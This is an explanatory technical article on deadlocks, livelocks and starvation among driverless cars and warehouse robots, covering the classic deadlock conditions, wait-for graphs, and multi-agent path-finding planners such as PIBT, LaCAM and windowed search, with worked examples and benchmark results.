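# Deadlocks and standoffs among autonomous vehicles and robots sharing physical space

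## What deadlock, livelock and gridlock mean for machines that move

A deadlock is a state in which every member of a group waits for another member of the same group, so none of them can move unless something outside the group changes. The word comes from computing, where the members are programs. It also applies to driverless cars and warehouse robots, because two machines cannot occupy the same piece of floor or road. In the simplest case, driverless car A heads east and driverless car B heads west on a street one lane wide, with no room to pass, and they stop nose to nose in the middle. Both have working sensors and brakes, and the software in each has correctly worked out that driving on would cause a crash. They will stay there as long as each plans to go forward only after the other has gone.

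An onlooker would call this a standoff, the everyday word for vehicles visibly blocking each other, whatever the cause. Engineers need more precise terms because a fix for one kind of blockage may not work on another. A can end the deadlock by reversing, but if A and B both reverse and then both drive in again, they have replaced it with a different problem.

### Four conditions, put into road space

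Engineers still use an analysis that goes back to *System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971), a survey of how the computers of the day got stuck. Its "tasks" were running programs and its "resources" were disk drives, memory and files. In the opening example, one task waits for a disk whose channel a second task controls, while the second task waits for the first to finish updating a file. Neither task needs more than the machine has, and the deadlock results only from the order in which resources were allocated. Coffman and colleagues added that the problem is one of logic and so can arise anywhere, and they illustrated this with a drawing of four cars at the corners of a square. Each car's resource is the space it stands on, and it must get the next space before it can release the one it has.

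A deadlock requires four conditions to hold at once.

The first is *mutual exclusion*, which means only one task can use a resource at a time. Computers can sometimes avoid this, since many programs can read the same file at once as long as none of them changes it. On a street it is unavoidable, because A and B cannot occupy the same ten metres of a single lane at the same time.

*Hold and wait*, which Coffman and colleagues call "wait for", means that a task keeps the resources it has while it waits for more. A car takes up a few metres of road whether or not it is moving. According to a University of Auckland course book, our traffic problems would be solved if a waiting vehicle needed no road space.

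*No preemption* means that nobody can take a resource from its holder before the holder has finished with it. On the narrow street, this is true as long as no tow truck comes and neither car backs up.

*Circular wait*, the last condition, is a closed chain in which each task holds what the next one needs. Here, A and B each occupy the space the other needs.

Two machines cannot occupy the same space, so mutual exclusion always applies to them, but a rule can prevent hold and wait. If no car may enter a single-lane stretch until the whole stretch is empty, a car that has to wait does so outside, where it blocks nobody. The equivalent rule in computing requires a task to request everything it needs at once and to start only when it has all of it. Coffman and colleagues point out that resources then sit unused for long periods, as most of a long lane does when it is reserved for one car at a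 time.

Circular wait cannot occur if every resource has a number and each task requests resources only in rising order. If the sections of the street are numbered from west to east, A may drive through, but B, which would need them in falling order, may not enter, so the street becomes one-way. Müller's (2025) dissertation on warehouse transport, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, describes the same measure for narrow aisles, each with a permanent direction of travel. Robots can then never meet head-on, but from either side they can enter only some of the aisles.

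That leaves preemption, which on a road mostly means reversing. Coffman and colleagues count it as a breach of "no preemption" when a task that cannot get its next resource gives up the ones it holds and requests them again later, as a car does when it backs out to the junction. (The Auckland book treats voluntary surrender under hold and wait, and keeps preemption for force from outside, but the street clears either way.) The effort preemption takes matters more than how it is classified. A computer can easily take a processor away from a program, because it can store the program's state and resume later. Taking away a magnetic tape may be much harder. For a car, the effort depends on how far it has to reverse, perhaps with a passenger on board.

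Coffman and colleagues also distinguish resources that by their nature cannot be preempted from resources that a system's designers never arranged to preempt. Suppose the road behind A is free, but A's driving system, the software that perceives, predicts and plans for the vehicle, does not allow long reversing manoeuvres. A then keeps its space because of a design decision, which an update could change. If somebody parks a third car right behind A and walks away, no update will let A back out. B may still have room to reverse, but if a parked car blocks B as well, only an outsider can end the deadlock, by towing a car or by coming back and driving one off.

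The wording of the fourth condition determines whether the four conditions guarantee a deadlock or only permit one. In course notes from the University of Virginia, a circular wait need only be *possible*, so the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Many narrow two-way streets meet this version of the conditions all day but seldom jam, because cars tend to arrive at different times. In the 1971 wording, the circular wait must actually exist, so the tasks in it are already stuck.

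### The wait-for graph

A wait-for graph shows the fourth condition as a closed loop. The graph has a point for each machine and an arrow from each machine to the one it is waiting for. For the two cars, one arrow goes from A to B and another from B back to A, and this loop is the deadlock.

Suppose one-way streets run clockwise around a city block, and a car stands on each of the four corners, waiting to move to the next. The arrows run from the north-west car to the north-east car, then to the south-east, the south-west and back to the north-west. No two of these cars face each other, and a driver in any of them would see only the back or side of a car that had stopped for no obvious reason. A fifth car queued behind the north-west car is also stuck, and it adds an arrow leading into the loop. Removing any one of the four corner cars would let the others go, but removing the fifth would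 free no other car because none of them needs its space.

Coffman and colleagues drew a slightly different diagram, with the spaces as points and an arrow from the space a car holds to the space it has requested. The two diagrams contain the same information when every space is distinct, as on a road. In that case, if the other three conditions hold, a loop is both necessary and sufficient for deadlock. Müller calls a loop necessary but *not* sufficient, which is true of the wider class of problems in which several resources are interchangeable. For example, in a depot with two charging bays, a robot in the first bay may be waiting to enter the aisle while a robot in the aisle is waiting for either bay. The two robots form a loop, but if the robot in the second bay finishes and leaves by a back door, the robot in the aisle can enter that bay, which breaks the loop without either robot backing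 up.

A loop also appears only after the deadlock has become certain. If the narrow street is 100 metres long, and *a* and *b* are the distances in metres that A has driven in from the west end and B from the east end, the bumpers meet when *a* + *b* = 100. If neither car reverses, *a* and *b* can only grow, so once both are above zero the cars are bound to meet. At *a* = 5 and *b* = 5, both cars are still moving, with 90 metres of empty road between them, and the graph has no arrows, but the deadlock is already certain. Coffman and colleagues describe a region of such states for two programs, in a diagram that plots one program's progress against the other's, and they call these states unsafe. Unlike a program, which cannot un-execute its instructions, a car can get back out of the region by reversing if the road behind it is clear.

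### Livelock, starvation, gridlock and stalls

In a livelock, the machines keep moving, or keep changing their choices, without getting nearer to their goals. Cars A and B each back out of the lane to let the other through, find it empty, and drive in again. Müller's example has two storage machines that repeatedly approach the same shelf and both retreat. He treats oscillation, in which the same pattern recurs, as one kind of livelock, because machines can also make a different evasive move each time and still get nowhere. The loop in the two cars' wait-for graph forms, vanishes and forms again, so a snapshot taken while the loop is absent shows no blockage.

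In starvation, the system as a whole keeps working. Suppose A waits at the west end while cars keep coming through from the east, each entering the lane before the previous one has left. Every car gets through except A. A has an arrow to whichever car is in the lane, but that car isn't waiting for anyone, so there is no loop and a search for loops won't detect the problem. Coffman and colleagues warned of something close to this in computers, where a job with heavy requirements can face long waits because the system keeps favouring others.

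Gridlock is a deadlock or near-deadlock that has spread over many vehicles and several junctions or aisles. If the queues behind the four cars on the city block grow until they cover the neighbouring crossings, they also stop cars that were not going around that block, and the queues behind those cars may close further loops. The definition includes near-deadlock because traffic can be gridlocked while a few vehicles still get through. Coffman and colleagues call a system "near deadlock" when it can advance only by serving one task at a time, and they thought that avoiding this state might matter more in practice than avoiding complete deadlock.

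In a stall, a vehicle stops even though no other vehicle is blocking it. Suppose A stops in the lane because it has lost its data connection or a sensor has failed, and B comes up and waits. The only arrow runs from B to A, so B can't get A moving by reversing. Some stalls come from indecision. Müller traces the idea of deadlock to the eleventh-century philosopher al-Ghazālī and his thirsty man, who cannot choose between two equally good glasses of water, but this is a stall because nobody is in the man's way.

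### Why a video of stationary cars settles so little

A one-minute video of cars A and B stopped nose to nose cannot show why they are stopped. They are deadlocked if each is waiting for the other, but the video would look the same if A had stalled because its radio was dead and B was waiting for it. The cars could also be in a livelock, pausing before both back up again, or be part of a gridlock whose loop closes three streets away. Similarly, a single car waiting at the end of the lane could be starving or ten seconds from its turn. Cameras record positions and speeds, but the arrows of the wait-for graph depend on what each vehicle would do if the other one moved.

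*STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made it possible to measure how much this matters in practice. It presents a tool that searches for deadlocks among simulated driverless cars. Driving systems, especially those based on neural networks, do not expose what they are waiting for, so the tool has to guess from the cars' movements which car is waiting for which. It draws an arrow from one car to another if the first has been practically motionless for a set time (five seconds in the experiments) and its path, extrapolated from its movement just before it stopped, would have crossed the other car's path at the same moment. It then looks for loops of arrows. For comparison, the researchers replaced this method with a timer that raised an alarm whenever cars had been stuck for a while, and they checked the alarms by watching recordings of the simulations.

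With a driving system called Roach, which learned to drive by trial and error, the reviewers confirmed 46% of the timer's alarms and 68% of those from the wait-for graph. With OpenCDA, a rule-based system whose cars exchange messages, they confirmed 20% and 40%. Most of the timer's alarms were therefore false, as were most of the graph's with OpenCDA, even though the graph method had the track of every car. These percentages don't account for deadlocks that either method missed. The reviewers also had to infer intentions from recordings, so their verdicts are much better than a timer's but don't establish the software's actual reasons. For an incident on a real street, where the public often has only a bystander's phone video, "the cars were deadlocked" is a hypothesis until someone produces the vehicles' logs.

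### Miscoordination, and two taxis that both want to go first

Deadlock describes which machines are waiting for which, whether or not they share a goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, uses the term *miscoordination* for cases where agents have a clear common objective but cannot fit their behaviour together to achieve it. The agents must have identical preferences over outcomes, like team-mates who win a prize together or not at all. Symmetric objectives, as when two agents each want a prize that only one can win, are not enough. When agents with differing goals fail to cooperate, the survey calls it *conflict*. Conflict in this sense needs no hostility and covers any result that the agents could have improved for one of them without making another worse off.

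In this version of the example, A and B are taxis, back at opposite ends of the narrow street, and neither has entered it. Each driving system scores outcomes by how late its own passenger arrives and, far more heavily, by whether anyone gets hurt. The delays below are invented, but their proportions are reasonable.

| Outcome | Cost to A | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|
| A goes first | none | 10 seconds |
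| B goes first | 10 seconds | none |
| Both wait for each other | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| They crash | worse than any delay | worse than any delay |

The four outcomes form six pairs, and the taxis rank five of those pairs the same way. They disagree only about who should go first, because going first saves ten seconds. Their preferences are therefore symmetric but not identical, so a standoff between them strictly counts as conflict. Hammond and colleagues nevertheless use two autonomous vehicles on one road as an example of goals close enough to count as common, because a collision would harm both far more than getting slightly ahead could help either. The approximation seems fair if the ten-second difference is kept in mind. Agents with truly identical preferences can coordinate by having one announce what it will do and the others adapt, since none gains by lying, but each of these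 taxis has a small reason to announce that it is going first.

A company that owns both taxis could remove even that reason by having each one minimise their combined delay. Both would then score the first two rows of the table at ten seconds, and their preferences would be identical in the strict sense. They could still get stuck, because the two good outcomes are now equal and neither car can use the shared objective to choose between them. If each settles on the outcome in which the other goes first, both wait. Hammond and colleagues call such choices incompatible strategies, and compare them to driving on the left and driving on the right, either of which works as long as everyone does the same.

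## Planning routes for a warehouse fleet so that no robot is trapped

The two taxis on the narrow street could get stuck because each driving system planned only its own car's movements. In a warehouse, one company usually runs all the robots and can use a single program, called a fleet planner, to plan all their movements. The planner has every robot's destination and doesn't need to predict which robot will give way. It can still trap robots, mainly because it has to produce plans quickly. The best possible plan for hundreds of robots takes too long to compute, and some of the faster methods can leave two robots facing each other forever.

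### The problem on a grid

Multi-agent path finding (MAPF) is the problem of finding routes for many robots on one map so that no two collide. The map is a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. In a warehouse, each node is usually a square of floor, joined by edges to the squares next to it. Time advances in equal steps, and in each step a robot either moves to a neighbouring node or stays where it is.

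Robot i occupies node xᵢ(t) at time t. In a valid plan, no two robots i and j may share a node, so xᵢ(t) = xⱼ(t) is forbidden. They also may not swap places along an edge, so xᵢ(t+1) = xⱼ(t) and xⱼ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) cannot both hold. A robot may enter a node in the same step that another leaves it, so a closed ring of robots can all move forward one node together. A valid plan is a solution if at some moment every robot is at its own goal. Planners compare solutions by the sum of the arrival times or by the time of the last arrival.

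*Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding* (Okumura, Machida and colleagues, 2019) summarizes earlier results showing that the difficulty depends on the map and on whether any solution will do or the best one is needed. If robots can use every edge in both directions, a known procedure finds a solution in a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of nodes. Finding the best solution is NP-hard, meaning that no known method has a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This is true even on plain grids, and getting the last arrival to within less than 4/3 of the best possible time is also NP-hard. One-way aisles prevent head-on meetings, but on one-way maps in general, even finding a solution is NP-complete.

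The number of possible joint moves grows quickly with the number of robots because their choices multiply. On a grid, each robot has up to five options per step (moving in one of four directions or waiting), so ten robots have up to 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, joint moves in a single step.

### Two robots and one passing bay

Take a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from west to east, with a passing bay beside square 3. Robot R stands on square 1 and has to reach 5, while robot S stands on 5 and has to reach 1. Alone, each would need four steps. Together they can manage it like this:

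| Time | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | bay | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 |

R takes six steps and S takes five, for a total of eleven, which is the lowest possible. One robot has to use the bay, which adds two moves to its route. The other has to wait at least one step because the first cannot be inside the bay before time 3.

Prioritised planning, a quick and widely used method, misses this solution. It ranks the robots, plans a shortest route for the first, and then plans each later robot a shortest route that avoids the routes already fixed. Suppose R ranks first. Its shortest route is straight ahead, reaching square 3 at time 2 and staying on square 5 from time 4 onwards. To let R pass, S would have to be in the bay by time 2, but getting there takes three moves. If S stays on square 4 or 5 instead, R's fixed route runs into it,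 and S can't get out without passing through R. The planner therefore finds no route for S. The corridor is symmetrical, so ranking S first fails in the same way.

If the bay is beside square 4 instead, S can reach it in two moves, so ranking R first succeeds, but ranking S first still fails. Li, Tinka and colleagues (2020), in *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses*, used a version of prioritised planning that draws a new random order whenever the last one fails. Redrawing the order would solve the corridor with the off-centre bay, but no order works when the bay is in the middle, because whichever robot is ranked first gets a route that never uses the bay.

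Conflict-based search plans routes without ranking the robots. It begins with both straight routes, which take eight steps in total, and finds the collision on square 3 at time 2. It then splits the problem into two branches, one barring R from square 3 at time 2 and the other barring S, and replans the barred robot's route in each. It keeps splitting the branch with the lowest total until that branch has no collisions, which in the corridor happens at eleven steps. Conflict-based search is *complete*, meaning it finds a solution whenever there is one, and its solutions have the lowest possible total. It also slows down badly as collisions multiply. In Li and colleagues' simulated sorting centre, it handled 100 robots but needed more than a minute for a plan at 200, although it had to resolve collisions only five steps ahead.

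Changing the building's layout can also keep robots from being trapped. On a *well-formed* map, any two places where a robot may stop for long are joined by a route that crosses no other such place. A parked robot then never blocks another robot's only route, and prioritised planning can always find a route for the next robot. The corridor doesn't qualify, because each robot's goal is the square on which the other starts. Li and colleagues point out that a typical storage warehouse may qualify, but a sorting centre, where robots drop parcels down chutes all over the floor, typically does not. Planning on a well-formed map also requires extra rules, such as reserving each robot's stopping place in advance. With 60 to 140 robots in a simulated warehouse, two planners that rely on well-formed maps delivered between 1% and 7% less than the method Li and colleagues proposed, though they computed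 each plan much faster.

### Planning a few steps at a time

In lifelong MAPF, each warehouse robot gets a new goal as soon as it reaches its current one, and the aim is to maximise throughput, the number of goals the fleet reaches per step. A complete plan is impossible because most of the goals don't exist yet, and a long plan will be out of date before the robots finish it.

Li and colleagues, several of them at Amazon Robotics, therefore proposed a rolling horizon with two settings. The window *w* is the number of steps for which the planner must keep routes free of collisions. Beyond the window, it ignores collisions and assumes that each robot follows its shortest route. The replanning period *h* is the number of steps the robots carry out before the planner starts again from their new positions. The window must be at least as long as the period, or the robots would carry out steps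 that the planner had not checked for collisions. If a robot might finish its goals before the next planning round, it gets another goal in advance.

A short window greatly reduces planning time. Li and colleagues simulated a sorting centre of 37 by 77 squares and replanned every five steps, using a search that decides during planning which robot should yield to which. With 700 robots, limiting the window to five steps cut the average planning time from 16 seconds to 3 and reduced throughput by less than 3%. With the same window, the method handled 1,000 robots, which filled 39% of the free squares, but each plan took 11 seconds. That may be too slow for a real sorting centre, since the planner would have only five seconds between plans if each step took one second.

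A short window can also make robots wait for ever. In Li and colleagues' example, twelve squares lettered A to L form a loop. Robot R is on B with its goal at E, and robot S is on the next square, C, with its goal at L. Each is three moves from its goal, but the other is in its way. With *w* = 2 and *h* = 2, the planner has both robots wait for two steps and then drive straight to their goals through each other. They would collide in the third step, but the planner ignores this because it falls outside the window. Each robot takes 2 + 3 = 5 steps, for a total of 10. The plan that would work sends S the long way round the loop in nine moves while R takes its three, for a total of 12. The planner minimises the total, so it chooses the first plan. Two steps later, both robots are still on B and C, so the planner chooses the same plan again.

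Whether the robots get trapped depends on the window length, *w*. Waiting through the window and then driving on takes 2(*w* + 3) timesteps in total across the robots, while the detour always takes 12, so waiting is shorter when *w* is below 3. *The Study of Highway for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2023) states more generally that robots may deadlock when no positions they can reach within the next *w* steps would leave them with a smaller total distance to their goals than waiting would.

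Li and colleagues added a progress check. After each planning round, the program counts the robots that will be closer to finishing their goals by the end of the window. If the count is below a chosen number *p*, the program lengthens the window and plans again. In the loop with *p* = 1, the count is zero at *w* = 2, so the program lengthens the window to 3. Waiting now costs 12, at least as much as the detour, and in the example the planner returns the detour. R reaches its goal in three steps, so the count is one and the robots set off.

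The check increases computing time. Li and colleagues tested it with 60 robots in a warehouse of 33 by 46 squares, starting from *w* = 5 and requiring all 60 to make progress. The window averaged about ten steps. Throughput was 2.10 goals per step, compared with 1.72 when the window was fixed at five, but each plan took 0.35 seconds instead of 0.07.

Even with the check, the method does not guarantee that any given robot will reach its goal, because Li and colleagues chose throughput over that guarantee. They give the example of a busy crossing where many robots drive from side to side and one needs to cross from top to bottom. The planner can maximise throughput by making that one robot wait for ever, which is called starvation. The progress check still passes every time because the other robots keep getting closer to their goals. An unlimited window doesn't help either, since making the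 one robot wait still maximises throughput.

### Priority inheritance with backtracking

Priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT), a method by Okumura and colleagues, plans only one step ahead, but on suitable maps it guarantees that every robot reaches its destination.

1. Every robot that is not on its goal gains one point of priority. A robot on its goal drops back to a small starting value between 0 and 1, different for each robot so that no two ever tie.
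2. PIBT goes through the robots from the highest priority to the lowest and skips any whose next square it has already settled.
3. For the robot whose turn it is, PIBT sorts the neighbouring squares and the robot's own square by their distance from its goal, with empty squares first among equals, and tries them in that order. It leaves out any square that another robot has reserved.
4. If the square is free, the robot reserves it. If a robot with no settled move stands there, that robot inherits the higher priority and has to find a square of its own immediately, by the same rule. It may not take the square of the robot that is pushing it, since the two would swap places.
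5. If the pushed robot finds a square, both moves stand. If it finds none, it stays put, the push fails, and the pushing robot tries the next square on its list.

Inheritance matters when a low-priority robot stands between a high-priority robot and a medium-priority one. The low-priority robot could not normally make the medium-priority robot move, so it would block the high-priority one. It can clear the way if it inherits the high-priority robot's rank. Okumura and colleagues took the idea from real-time computing, where a low-priority program may hold a resource that an urgent one needs.

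Step 5 is the backtracking, which the computer completes before any robot moves. In Okumura and colleagues' illustration with seven robots, robot 7 pushes 6, which pushes 5, which pushes 4, which pushes 3, and robot 3 has nowhere to go. The failure passes back to 4, which has no alternative, and then to 5, which pushes robot 1 instead. Robot 1 pushes robot 2, and robot 2 finds an empty square. Success then passes back up the chain to robot 7.

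PIBT gets R and S out of the loop in which the rolling-horizon planner left them. Suppose R has the higher priority. It needs square C, which S occupies, so S inherits R's priority and looks for another square. S can't move to B because R is coming from there, so it backs up to D. R pushes S on to E and then to F, and reaches its own goal at E in three steps. R's priority then drops below S's. S's goal, L, is six moves from F in either direction, and S takes the direction that begins with an empty square. It arrives at time 9. Their arrival times total 12, the same as for the detour that had looked too long because of the planner's short window.

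The guarantee applies to maps on which every two neighbouring squares lie on a loop that visits no square twice. A grid qualifies if blocking any one square would leave the rest connected, and so does a one-way ring. On such a map the robot with the highest priority can always take its best square. Any robot in its way can move along the loop, pushing the next robot ahead of it, and if every square of the loop is full, the last robot moves into the square that the first is leaving. The robot with the highest priority therefore gets one move closer in every step and reaches its goal within *d* steps, where *d* is the length of the shortest route between the two squares that are farthest apart. Its priority then drops, and another robot has the highest. With *n* robots, each reaches its goal within *d* × *n* steps.

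This also prevents starvation. On a qualifying map, the lone robot at the busy crossing gains a point for every step it waits, so it eventually outranks the whole stream. The bound is loose, though. For the loop it is 6 × 2 = 12 steps, not far from the nine that S needed. But for 800 robots on an open grid of 32 by 32 squares it is 62 × 800 = 49,600 steps, or nearly 14 hours at one second per step. PIBT also doesn't guarantee that all the robots will be on their goals at the same time, so strictly it doesn't solve the original, one-off MAPF problem. This hardly matters in a warehouse, where no robot has to stay on its goal.

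PIBT is also fast. On an ordinary laptop, it planned complete routes for 1,000 robots on a map of 43,151 squares in at most five seconds. Okumura and colleagues report that its solutions averaged less than 1.5 times the optimum.

The corridor with the passing bay has no loop, and PIBT fails there. When R has the higher priority, the robots advance to squares 3 and 4, R pushes S back to 5, and R follows to 4, having passed the bay that would have solved the problem. S is now in a dead end on the square that R needs, so the push fails. R's next-best square is the one it is already on, so it stays there, and the next step is the same. Each robot's priority rises by one point per step, so R's stays higher. *Deadlock-Free Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Problem* (2022) attributes PIBT's trouble with dead ends to this unchanging order.

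Many real sites look more like the corridor than like an open grid. *Standby-Based Deadlock Avoidance Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Tasks* (Yamauchi, Miyashita and Sugawara, 2022) covers forklift-like robots that carry loads of half a tonne to a tonne around construction sites, where pickup points lie at dead ends and detours are few and long. The planner finds the squares where a stopped robot would cut the map in two. Robots queuing for a pickup point wait only on other squares, clear of dead ends, so that traffic can always get around them. As robots take up waiting places, the planner removes those squares from the map and repeats the computation. This method guarantees that robots avoid deadlock on mazes where PIBT has no guarantee, but the maze must contain some loops. The five-square corridor has no safe waiting squares, because every square either is a dead end or cuts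 the map in two.

Turning causes problems for PIBT even on good maps. The method assumes that a pushed robot leaves its square in the same step, but many warehouse robots must rotate on the spot before driving in a new direction. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) points out that a successful push then no longer guarantees that the square will be empty, which breaks the reasoning behind PIBT, and proposes a modified version.

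### Planners that go round in circles

The loop of twelve squares can also produce a livelock. With *w* = 2, waiting is one of several plans that cost 10. Another is for S to back up one square with R close behind, which costs the same because R gets one move closer to its goal and S gets one move further from its own. If the planner breaks the tie by choosing to back up in one round and move forward again in the next, the two robots go back and forth forever. The progress check with *p* = 1 would not detect this, because one of the robots gets closer to its goal in each round.

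The planner falls into this because it starts afresh each time, with no record of where the robots have been. *Windowed MAPF with Completeness Guarantees* (Veerapaneni, Saleem and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that instead stores an estimate of the remaining cost for each arrangement of the robots, initially the sum of their distances to their goals. Whenever the robots leave an arrangement or wait in it, the planner raises that arrangement's estimate to the cost of the step plus the estimate for the next arrangement, if that sum is higher.

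For R on B and S on C, the estimate starts at 3 + 3 = 6. One step adds 2, one for each robot, and the best arrangements they can reach also have an estimate of 6, so the new estimate for B and C is 8. Waiting there or going back there now gives a total of 2 + 8 = 10, while the best untried arrangements give 2 + 6 = 8. Each visit raises the estimate for that arrangement, until the robots have backed out of the stretch where they block each other. Veerapaneni and colleagues prove that on a finite two-way map all robots eventually reach their goals if a solution exists, even if the planner looks only one step ahead.

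With many robots, there are too many arrangements to penalise one by one. The planner therefore records which robots kept which others from making a better move, much as in a wait-for graph, and penalises only the connected group that is stuck. The proof also requires the best step in each round, which can take several seconds to find, according to *Real-Time LaCAM* (Liang, Veerapaneni and colleagues, 2025). *Dynamic Agent Grouping ECBS* (2025) aims to extend the guarantee to faster solvers that accept a step within a fixed factor of the best.

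Liang and colleagues instead used a search method called LaCAM, which explores arrangements of the whole fleet and uses PIBT to propose a single next arrangement for each. When the search returns to an arrangement it has already seen, it tries a different next step. On the first five returns, it forces the first robot to make each of its five possible moves in turn. On the next 25, it forces the combinations for the first two robots, and so on, until in the worst case it has tried every combination for the whole fleet. This makes LaCAM complete if it can run to the end. If it has to stop after a few milliseconds and start afresh from the robots' new positions, it can lead them in circles, like any other planner that keeps no memory of earlier arrangements.

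Real-Time LaCAM keeps its search record from one round to the next and, after each move, rearranges it to start from the robots' current positions. Liang and colleagues tested it on standard maps with time limits between 0.01 and 100 milliseconds per round. It solved exactly as many problems as LaCAM did without interruptions, while a version that discarded the record between rounds did extremely badly on the harder maps under the shorter limits. With the two shortest limits, however, Real-Time LaCAM's routes were 10 to 100 times worse on a crowded 32-by-32 map and on a warehouse map. No robot was stuck permanently, but progress might have been slow enough to look like a deadlock. Rearranging the record assumes that robots can retrace every move, which they can't do in one-way aisles.

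### Competition results and the planners of 2025 and 2026

The League of Robot Runners, a competition for lifelong planners, allows one second of computing per step for fleets of hundreds or thousands of robots. According to Liang and colleagues, the 2023 winner used PIBT to plan a limited number of steps ahead, then spent the rest of the second improving that plan by replanning groups of robots in parallel. The winning team still named deadlock in crowded areas as a significant challenge.

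The most recent figures come from *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave an AI coding agent, Codex Astra, a simulator, a goal and some existing planners, including PIBT, and let it rewrite and test the code for 42 hours, at a cost of about $700. They compared the resulting planner, PLATM, with the top two entries in the combined track of the 2024 competition, where programs also assign tasks to robots. The map was a 32-by-32 grid with 819 free squares. A 90-degree turn took a full step, and each planner had one second per step on 16 processor cores. The table gives the average number of completed tasks over eight runs. The shares of occupied squares and the tasks per step are calculated from the paper's figures.

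| Robots | Free squares occupied | No Man's Sky (2024 entry) | Kitty Knight (2024 entry) | PLATM | PLATM, tasks per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 645 | 687 | 737 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 24% | 1,208 | 1,219 | 1,357 | 2.3 |
| 400 | 49% | 2,384 | 1,957 | 2,648 | 3.3 |
| 700 | 85% | 2,611 | 1,280 | 2,790 | 2.8 |
| 800 | 98% | 3,151 | 2,065 | 4,253 | 2.1 |

In the last row, 800 robots share 819 squares, and all three planners keep them moving. The coding agent's early attempts with standard PIBT completed only 54 tasks there, because of deadlocks and missed time limits. Making waiting robots turn in advance towards their next move raised the count to about 2,400, which suggests that turning caused much of the trouble. The last column shows that throughput falls after 400 robots. With 800, the fleet finishes about a third fewer tasks per step than with 400, so a planner that avoids deadlock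 can still lose much of its throughput to crowding.

The comparison has some limits. Eder and colleagues ran the older entries themselves, so these aren't official scores, and when they wrote, the archives of the later competitions were not yet public. PLATM also includes settings tuned to the map. The scores don't measure starvation either, since the rules don't require fairness between tasks, and a planner could neglect an awkward task throughout the run and still win.

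In a second project, Eder and colleagues did demand fairness, asking the coding agents for a planner that provably completes every goal it accepts unless somebody withdraws or replaces that goal. Several of them work for KNAPP, a company that builds automated warehouses. The planner, CGAR, accounts for the robots' real shapes and speeds instead of reducing their motion to steps between squares. It first picks a set of standing places, at least one more than there are robots, connected so that robots can shift from one to the next like tiles in a sliding puzzle. It then permits a movement only if it can find a plan that would bring all the robots back to the standing places afterwards. In Coffman and colleagues' terms, this keeps the fleet out of the unsafe region, where no robot is stuck yet but a deadlock has become certain.

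As long as that condition holds, CGAR can use any method to speed up traffic, including PIBT-style pushes. It also tracks the oldest unfinished goal. If that goal stays open too long, CGAR stops assigning other movements, lets the current ones finish and returns all robots to the standing places. It then shifts robots aside, one at a time, until the robot with the oldest goal has reached it. In a fleet of *n* robots, at most *n* − 1 unfinished goals can be older than any given one, so every goal is eventually reached.

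Li and colleagues had found that a guarantee can conflict with high throughput, and CGAR's history supports this. The first version enforced the guarantee so strictly that the robots moved nearly one at a time and completed almost no orders. After 178 hours of development, the final version completed 775 orders an hour with 65 robots in a simulation of a KNAPP warehouse, compared with 488 for KNAPP's own planner. CGAR also outperformed KNAPP's planner on five other layouts, with 8 to 32 robots, but that planner needs tuning for each site and had not been tuned for these.

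Machine learning is another way to build such a planner. Müller trained robots by trial and error to handle deadlocks and found that they did better than robots following fixed rules in complex, crowded layouts. Where there was plenty of room, the fixed rules remained competitive because they need less computing.

CGAR's proof assumes that every movement, once started, finishes in finite time. Li and colleagues make the stronger assumption that robots carry out every plan perfectly. A robot that breaks down in an aisle violates both assumptions, while one that runs late violates only the second.

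## What goes wrong when warehouse robots run late or crowd together

A collision-free plan stays collision-free only while every robot follows it. Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenRing* that real vehicles stop for picks, wait for people and report their positions late. Even a two-second delay can cause a crash or a deadlock.

### One robot stops for two seconds

Three places on a warehouse floor form a one-way ring, with robots driving from X to Y, Y to Z and Z back to X. Each place holds one robot and has its own entrance and exit. Robot R must pass through X and then Y, robot S through Y and then Z, and robot T through Z and then X. The fleet planner sends R and T in first and holds S back until they have gone. In the right-hand column of the table, R stops in X for two seconds, perhaps because its load has shifted.

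| Second | The plan | R stops for two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R in X, T in Z | R in X, T in Z |
| 2 | R in Y, T in X | R in X, T in Z |
| 3 | S in Y, R and T gone | R in X, S in Y, T in Z |
| 4 | S in Z | R in X, S in Y, T in Z |
| 5 | all gone | R in X, S in Y, T in Z |

If the robots followed the plan by the clock, T would drive into R at second 2. In the right-hand column, they follow a more careful rule. Each robot sets off at its planned time but waits if the place ahead is occupied, so T stays in Z. At second 3, S moves into Y as planned because Y is empty. R is ready to move again at second 4, but now S blocks R, T blocks S and R blocks T. The robots have not collided, but all three are permanently stuck.

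The usual fix is to enforce the planned order in which robots pass through each place and ignore the planned times. In the plan, R goes through Y before S, so S may not enter Y until R has passed through, even if Y is empty.

Engineers record such rules in an action dependency graph, which has a point for every move in the plan and an arrow from each move to any move that must wait for it. Robots report the moves they finish, and the program releases a move once everything it depends on is complete. If the arrows form no loop, at least one unfinished move always has nothing left to wait for, so the fleet cannot deadlock. According to *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025), this holds however long the delays are, provided they end. If R breaks down for good, S and T will wait forever.

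The method also excludes some plans that ordinary multi-agent path finding allows, such as a full ring of robots all moving forward in the same step. Under the order rule, each robot would have to wait for the one ahead to leave, so none could start. Other plans in which one robot enters a place just as another leaves it are safe but slow, because the second robot sets off only after the first has finished its move. In the example, R gets out two seconds late, but S and T get out three seconds late. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* therefore requires plans without such close following.

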